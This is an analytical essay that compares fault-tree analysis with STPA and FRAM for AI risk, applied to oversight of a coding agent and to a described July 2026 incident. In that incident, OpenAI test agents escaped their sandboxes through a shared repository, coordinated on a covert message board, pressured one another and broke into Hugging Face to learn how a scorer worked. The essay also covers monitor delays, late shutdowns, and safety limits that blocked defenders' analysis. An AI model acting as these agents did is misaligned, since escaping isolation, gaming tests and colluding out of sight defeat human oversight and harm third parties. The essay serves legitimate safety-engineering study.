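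An AI system can be either the controller in a control loop or the thing being controlled. In the main worked example, an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. An analyst following the prompts would consider the agents' mistakes, whether their reports reach their human supervisors, and whether instructions to change course take effect. An agent might do exactly what it was trained to do and still create a hazard if nobody had imposed the right constraints on it.

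Barrett and colleagues say they considered a simple loop during normal operation and did not fully address systems with several agents, AI that improves itself, or arrangements with no single controller. They also do not address alignment, or whether an AI system's aims match those of the people it is meant to serve. They assume the system exists and do not ask whether anyone should train or deploy it. They say it is an open question whether their framework would apply to a superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

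These exclusions matter for anyone who hopes to replace a list of prerequisites with a control structure. The usual lists include dispositions, and this framework doesn't help analysts decide whether a model has a dangerous one. It helps them see how people could lose the ability to notice or correct a problem, whatever the model's dispositions. The two analyses can therefore both be correct and cover different parts of the same threat.

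In STPA, an analyst can also choose whether to treat loss of control as a loss, meaning something bad in itself, or as a hazard that may lead to a loss such as deaths. Barrett and colleagues report that AI safety researchers are divided on this. Barrett and Baum also made this choice in their fault tree when they assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. STPA does not settle the question, because stakeholders have to name their losses before the analysis begins.

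### Who is in charge of the coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and FRAM to their generic company's coding agent. They also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a description of how people intend to run a system for gaps and contradictions. AI companies do not publish such a description in one place, so the researchers assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company reports on particular models, and American and European law.

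The resulting model has 15 controllers: five AI systems, such as the monitors that read the agent's sessions; four pieces of infrastructure, such as the sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach; and six human roles. STECA identified about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The companies' documents are fairly detailed on monitoring and enforcement, so most of the points there concern quantities. For example, it is unclear whether a monitor that takes 30 minutes is fast enough for an agent that acts within seconds, or whether there are enough reviewers for the volume of code.

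The documents are much thinner on who is responsible for what. Four tasks have no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the agent's work
- reporting incidents

Californian law already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might reasonably expect to find out who produces them.

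A related gap is that the documents do not identify anyone who writes and revises the rules the safeguards enforce. They describe a sandbox, access controls, a list of permitted commands, and automatic tests that flag changes to security-relevant code. Each safeguard could enforce its rules perfectly while the rules became too loose. Code review would probably not reveal this, because reviewers look at each change separately, not at their combined effect. The lack of a steward for the rules would allow the correlated drift described earlier.

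The most striking gap is that the documents name someone who can expand the agent's use, by allowing temporary deployment inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. In a crisis, staff could lose hours finding out who has the authority to restrict the agent. A list of prerequisites would probably miss this gap, because it is neither an event nor a property of the model. An analyst can find it by comparing who may expand the agent's use with who may reduce it.

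These findings all concern what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the owners may exist but be undisclosed. If so, the gap is in outsiders' knowledge rather than the company's controls, which matters to a regulator but may not make the agent any more dangerous.

### A stop command that comes too late

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. All three act, directly or indirectly, on the shared code. The analysis started from six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. One unsafe command that leads to this hazard is a late shutdown, in which the safety team stops an instance of the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

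A shutdown can come too late in at least two ways, even if everyone makes the right decision in the end. The team may recognise the danger at once but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, a 30-minute delay allows 180 more actions. A company could truthfully list "we can shut the agent down" among its safeguards, but with that delay, the shutdown would not prevent harm that takes five minutes.

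The FRAM analysis adds two patterns in which ordinary work weakens the feedback that people rely on. In the first, the company replaces the model and the agent's behaviour changes, but the monitors remain tuned to the old model. Unlike drift, this mismatch appears suddenly, and it may be greatest when the new model is least familiar. In the second, a human code reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then tends to confirm what the agent said it meant to do instead of judging the code independently. More time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer has already read the explanation.

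Both patterns are plausible, and a company could test them easily. It could run the monitors on recorded sessions from a new model before releasing it to staff, or plant faults in the code and hide the explanation from half the reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues had no data of this kind. They worked from published accounts of how people are supposed to use the agent, whereas FRAM calls for observing how people actually use it. They also report dropping two ideas. The first, in which information leaked through side effects of the agent's work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the second was only ordinary software quality management.

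The researchers admit that different analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and identify different hazards, though the diagram at least lets others inspect those choices. They also admit that they lacked the data to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, so a reader cannot tell which of the 50 points to deal with first.

The most serious limit for AI is FRAM's assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. A model that deliberately adapted its behaviour to evade its monitors would violate that assumption. None of the patterns depends on such a model, so they remain valid as descriptions of ordinary failure. But a company that corrected all of them would still not know whether its safeguards could withstand an agent looking for weaknesses. AI threat decompositions have an advantage here because many of them start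 from that possibility.

### What a fault tree might have found

A rough attempt suggests that it would have found some of them. Take as top event "a session of the agent causes serious harm", and suppose that the only protection is to stop the session. With plus signs for OR and a dot for AND:

Harm = D · (F + L + N + X)

D means the agent begins doing something harmful, F means no monitor flags it, L means the warning or the stop command comes too late, N means nobody has the authority to stop the session, and X means the stop command does not work. An analyst who asked why nobody had stopped the session could plausibly think of L and N. Unlike the list of gaps, the tree also shows that D and L together are a minimal cut set, so once the agent has begun, a late warning is enough for harm to occur even if somebody has full authority and the stop command works.

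The analyst would have been less likely to notice that the power to expand deployment had no counterpart, or that the explanation influences the reviewer. This tree also has the same weakness as the reactor tree, because it is easy to draw after reading the STPA results. Finding out what a fault-tree team would discover unaided requires asking a team that hasn't read those results.

### What a fair comparison would need

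Both teams should be experienced in their own method and have the same documents, hours and access to staff. The fault-tree team should also be free to use the "what happens if" methods that NASA recommends alongside fault trees, because few engineers would defend using a fault tree alone to find hazards, and the method's own handbook advises against it.

The organisers need problems that are real but unknown to the teams. Published incidents are unsuitable because analysts who follow AI will have read about them, and any language model the analysts use may have been trained on reports of them. A developer could supply unpublished near misses. It should include every near miss from a given period, whether or not its existing methods had predicted it, to avoid the bias in the fertilizer study. Another option is to build a replica of a company's systems and plant flaws in the model, the tools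 and the lines of authority.

Several teams should use each method, and the organisers should randomly assign suitably experienced people to the teams. With only one team per method, a difference in results could easily be due to chance. Suppose there are 20 planted flaws, and the STPA team finds 12 while the fault-tree team finds 8. If both teams had an even chance of finding each flaw, a gap of at least four in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. Results also depend heavily on the analysts, so two STPA teams could differ by more than the two methods do.

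Scorers should see the results in a common format, without knowing which method produced them. They should count false alarms as well as discoveries, because a team that lists a thousand possibilities will include most of the real flaws without helping anyone decide what to repair. They should also record the kind of flaw each team found. If STPA teams found more gaps in authority and fault-tree teams found more single points of failure, a company would have good reason to use both methods.

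The hardest requirement to meet may be finding a developer willing to take part. In the aviation project, the specialists told Thomas and Van Houdt that companies are reluctant to bring more powerful methods to regulators, because new findings may delay certification and invite scrutiny that competitors avoid. An AI company would have the same reason to hold back. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving full operational data to an auditor in confidence and publishing only summaries. An independent group could get the records it needs to run the comparison in the same way, as long as the company cannot stop the group from publishing the result.

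## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, analysed both ways

Until somebody runs such a comparison, a well-documented incident is a rough substitute. Hindsight makes it impossible to test whether either method would have found the problem in advance, but we can still compare which facts each method can include and which repairs each leads to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

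OpenAI released a detailed technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, released a detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so what is known about the safeguards depends mostly on OpenAI's own account.

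### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

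All the agents could fetch software from a shared repository inside OpenAI. The repository features in almost every stage of OpenAI's timeline:

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the repository during training | Did not notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the repository | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
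| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in the repository | Traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the repository until it went down | Found the takeover, rebuilt the repository, closed the routes they knew of and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet by another route, set up a new message board and found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed | Did not notice |
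| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) repeated the agent figures in November.

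No safeguard at OpenAI is known to have ended the attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face login details it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those details.

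### What the agents were after

The first reports described a simple motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers so they could pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report says much the same.

Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' written reasoning and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the final answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained by a forbidden method.

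The largest known attack by AI agents depended on a mistaken belief about how a test was marked. The agents thought OpenAI was checking how they got their answers, but it wasn't, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they had.

The two motives are hard to separate. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, classified the motives, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work closely. The agents' interest in the scorer is still well supported, because it explains why they carried on after they had the answers, but the ranking of the two motives is less certain.

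OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records another clarification that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate.

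### The break-in as a list of prerequisites

Take as top event "agents from an OpenAI test break into another company's systems". It required at least five things:

- C: the agents are able to break into a company's live systems
- D: they pursue a passing score by means they know to be outside the task
- O: they get out onto the internet
- E: the other company has weaknesses they can use
- L: nobody stops them in time

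With a dot for AND, as before:

Break-in = C · D · O · E · L

Existing decompositions already contained the first three. Carlsmith counts hacking among the abilities that bring power, and the safety-case template by Goemans and colleagues is built around tests of that ability. Barrett and Baum's six conditions include the failure of containment and of human attempts to make an AI's goals safe. Neither their conditions nor Carlsmith's premises include E, and L is at most implied by the failure of containment.

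However, the match is less close than the labels suggest. Barrett and Baum were considering a superintelligence and Carlsmith power-seeking systems, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test. One of the main coordinating agents seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face after finding no connection to its task. The incident was not a takeover, and it provides little evidence about whether agents would try to keep control of what they had seized. But it provides evidence that capability, a harmful disposition and failed isolation can coincide in systems far below superintelligence.

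Drawing the tree has two benefits. First, it shows how much depended on the repository, which was both the agents' way out and the place where they shared their discoveries. If no agent could have carried out the attack alone, C and O both depended on the repository, much as both fire detectors depended on one power supply. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones in their wider cheating research that none could have reached alone, but they do not establish this for the attack itself.

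The tree also shows the weakness of the repair in early July. Several flaws in the repository could each let an agent out, so they belong under an OR gate beneath O. OpenAI closed the ones it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, by a route OpenAI had not closed. An analyst who had listed only the known flaws would have marked O as prevented.

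D needs its own branch for the circumstances that brought the disposition out. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists four conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: a task that is very hard or impossible, scoring based only on the final answer, agents with broad abilities, and no penalty for harming others. Three of these concern how people set up the test. The article came out after the incident, so its list benefits from hindsight too.

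The formula also leaves out how the disposition developed. The research model trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board and could reach the internet. OpenAI later found cases in which agents earned reward during training by getting around the limits of their environment. Over one training run, agents probed the infrastructure more and more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing between them rose sharply. The failed isolation in May and June therefore probably strengthened the disposition that helped defeat isolation in July. To represent this, an analyst would have to unroll the tree over time and make the earlier O one of the causes of the later D. This evidence comes only from OpenAI's own review. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

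### The break-in as a control structure

The main safety constraint was that agents had to stay in their sandboxes, isolated from one another and from the outside world. OpenAI relied on network controls, monitoring tools, on-call staff and the leaders above them to enforce this.

The network controls blocked the agents' own connections but did not adequately limit what the repository could do on their behalf. The agents created their first message board without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given them a shared login for fetching software, and they used it to leave files for one another. As in the batch reactor, the parts worked as specified.

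On 27 June the on-call staff had good feedback. They had connected the alert with ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a stepping stone to other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the staff advised letting the run continue. One plausible reason is that suspicious network activity looks normal during a hacking test. The staff may have thought the agents were doing their assigned work inside a closed environment, a belief Leveson would call a wrong process model.

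The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had less information. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand its significance on 5 and 6 July, although one team had seen agents using it in May and responders had seen it in June. The leaders treated the repository as vulnerable software, repaired it, and then approved, or at least did not prevent, a restart with the same benchmark. OpenAI later found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

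The agents changed one another's behaviour too. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The share rose quickly from about 20 percent once one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others ran experiments to help the group even though this ruined their own chance of passing, sometimes under pressure from agents that had recruited them.

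The agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But overall, their influence on one another spread the attack. Colleagues who lend an agent their permissions mostly add to what it can do, whereas these agents also gave one another aims and excuses. Evaluators who test one agent at a time would probably miss both.

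None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which one considered it. In one of these, the agent noted that there was no user to notify. An analyst who had drawn the control structure in advance might have noticed that agents had no obvious way to report a problem to staff, though a reporting channel would help only if agents were inclined to use it.

There were gaps outside OpenAI as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model OpenAI blames. Experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say OpenAI's report leaves open what controls and governance the industry should adopt.

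In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the company tried to analyse the attack with closed AI models, but their safety limits blocked the work, so it had to use an open model instead. Limits on discussing attacks may be sensible in general, but here they slowed the victim while the attacking agents ran with such limits switched off. A tree of the break-in has no natural place for this interaction, because it happened on the defenders' side.

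### What each analysis would repair

OpenAI's plan has four parts, and either analysis could have suggested most of it:

| What OpenAI changed | Entry in the tree | Gap in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent layers of isolation, and no direct route out through shared services | O | Agents could act through the repository |
| Training against cheating and unauthorised access | D | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour |
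| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning, with alerts at any hour | L | Warnings did not reach those who needed them |
| Clear responsibility for decisions to pause, isolate and restart | L | Existing incident categories did not fit misbehaving agents |

OpenAI cannot be sure it has made any one of the five prerequisites impossible, so it has good reason to work on several at once.

The control structure is more useful for the last two rows. A tree can include "staff let the run continue", but the control analysis also covers what staff believed, what information they had and what they were supposed to do when in doubt. OpenAI's new procedure addresses the last of these. OpenAI expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the run had continued despite a real alert. OpenAI also plans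 to specify who may pause a run and who may approve resuming it, which addresses the kind of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published documents.

The analysis also suggests repairs missing from OpenAI's plan. OpenAI considers impossible tasks a significant cause and has disabled ExploitGym, but its plan does not include screening future tests for such tasks. The plan also gives agents no way to report that a task is impossible or that other agents are misbehaving. Stricter scoring alone could backfire. If OpenAI began checking how agents obtained their answers but left impossible tasks in the test, the scorer that the agents had imagined would exist, and they would have a real reason to attack it.

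OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after seeing what the agents had done. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the June alert did not stop the run.

A later incident is a better test, if the allegations are true. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. He alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. He also alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI had greatly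 improved detection but not the step from detection to shutdown, and the delay was four times the limit in its own plan.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real systems from a supposed simulation, were simpler.

The same five-part tree fits Anthropic's case only after some rewording. The agents could already reach the internet, so none had to escape a sandbox. A model that believed it was in a simulation could also attack a real organisation without knowingly going outside its task. Escape and deliberate rule-breaking are therefore INUS conditions, necessary for the route taken at OpenAI but not for every break-in. A tree with "the agent escapes its sandbox" as a prerequisite would not have covered Anthropic's case, whereas one with "the agent can reach the internet" covers both.

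In the control structure, the problem is that the people running the tests wrongly believed the environment had no internet access. The models' instructions repeated the error, and no feedback corrected it at the time.

This fits Leveson's account, which centres on wrong process models. But two incidents are too few to rank the two methods, especially when both came from tests of hacking and the analyst knows the outcome of each. A fault-tree team could well have asked whether somebody had left the connection open.

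Either method leads to a simple precaution. Before each run, a script could try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox and cancel the test if it succeeded. This would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake, but it would not have caught OpenAI's, because that sandbox had no open connection to find and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had yet discovered.
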